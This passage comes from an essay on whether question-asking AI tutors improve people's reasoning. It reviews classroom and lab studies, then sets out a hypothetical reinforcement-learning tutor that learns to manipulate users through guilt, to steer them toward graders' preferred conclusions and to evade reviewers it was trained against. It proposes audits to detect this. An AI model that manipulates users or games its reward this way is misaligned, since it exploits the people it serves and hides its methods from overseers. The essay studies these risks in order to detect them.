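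The study by Favero and colleagues also shows how hard it is to score reasoning. Teachers scored the essays on five criteria, but the researchers dropped two, the use of evidence and the fair treatment of opposing views, because the teachers agreed on them no more often than chance would predict. The second is what a Socratic assistant should improve. Pupils who carried ideas from the conversation into their revisions tended to gain more, but this may be because abler pupils are more likely to do both.

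The pupils knew that a chatbot was questioning them and that the decisions were theirs, but not that the researchers were comparing two designs. MAIKE used no obvious means of manipulation, unless questions about a weak paragraph were embarrassing enough to count as one.

The earlier research that Favero and colleagues summarise is more favourable. Danry and colleagues found that people spotted faulty logic more accurately when an AI framed its feedback as a question than when it explained the fault. In a study by Wang, people writing in a second language improved more at using evidence and answering counterarguments with a Socratic assistant than with ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates. The only evidence so far on *Critical Inker* (2026), a similar writing tool, is a few users' comments. One wrote "let me think for myself", while others found that it asked about things they had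 already dealt with.

These studies of logic and essay writing suggest that asking people questions can help them reason, at least while the questioner is present. But the experiments on moral questions measured the conclusions people reached, not how well they reasoned, so whether a chatbot can make people reason better about morality remains largely untested.

### A tutor rewarded for good reasoning

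Suppose a company builds an AI tutor to improve people's moral reasoning. Users write a short argument about a moral question, talk to the tutor and then write another. A grader gives each text up to ten points for sound inferences, relevant evidence and answers to objections. The company trains the tutor by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward is the gain in points between the two texts, and the training doesn't specify how the tutor should achieve it.

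Suppose a plain question, such as "What would the residents reply?", raises the score by 2 points on average. Reminding users of something they feel guilty about raises it by 5 points for six people in ten, who go back to the evidence and work hard. The other four are upset and gain nothing. The average gain is 3 points, so training will favour guilt. If the tutor can also learn from its notes which users respond to guilt, it can use guilt on those six and the plain question on the other four, raising the average gain to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 points.

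The company concludes from a rise in the average gain from 2 to 3.8 that its tutor has become a better teacher. Users may now write better arguments, but the reward depends only on the two texts. If a plain question and a guilty memory would lead Dana to write the same paragraph, both get the same reward, and no one can tell from the score which the tutor used. More users or stricter graders won't help, because the texts don't contain that information. Something similar happened in the Swiss classrooms, where quite different conversations produced nearly the same rate of improvement.

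The score can also rise without users reasoning any better. The tutor may teach them to mention an objection they haven't thought about, because graders reward mentioning one. If the graders oppose closing shelters, they may unknowingly find arguments against closure more convincing, and the tutor will then earn points by moving users to that side.

To find out how the tutor gets its results, the company has to record what the tutor said, which notes about the user it drew on, and what evidence it had but left out. Reviewers who don't know the scores can look for appeals to guilt, rivalry or vanity, but they will miss some, since a remark like Omar's looks like ordinary news. So the company should also do what the conspiracy experiments did and remove one part of the tutor's method at a time. If users still gain 3.8 points from a version that keeps the questions and facts but drops the personal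 remarks, the remarks were unnecessary, but if the gain falls to 2, the remarks produced nearly half of it.

Deducting points whenever a reviewer spots a lever would discourage the obvious ones, but it would also reward the tutor for using any that reviewers don't recognise. The company should therefore keep some of the reviewing out of the training, so that the tutor can't adapt to it.

The company could also test whether the gain depends on concealment by telling half its users exactly how the tutor tries to influence them. Dana, for example, would need to be told that the tutor mentions her sister because guilt has worked on her before, not just that it is meant to improve her reasoning. If the gain disappears among the users who are told, it depended on concealment. If it remains, the tutor may still be working through pressures such as guilt, but openly.

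Neither the records nor disclosure would reliably show whether the tutor favours a conclusion. To test this, the company needs questions on which its designers have no preferred answer, and evidence that it can vary. It could invent a town and give each user one of two reports about closing the town's library. Suppose users start at odds of 4 to 1 that closure would be harmless. Careful readers should end at 2 to 1, or 67 percent, if their report is 2 to 1 evidence against that view, and at 8 to 1, or 89 percent, if it is 2 to 1 evidence in favour. If both groups finish near 50 percent, the tutor has pushed them there, even if they write well.

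A tutor that used guilt only to make people read closely would pass this test, since its users would end up at 67 and 89 percent, as they should. The company would still need the records to discover that the tutor had used guilt. To find out whether users had learned to look for the evidence themselves, the company would also need to test them some weeks later, on a new question and without the tutor.
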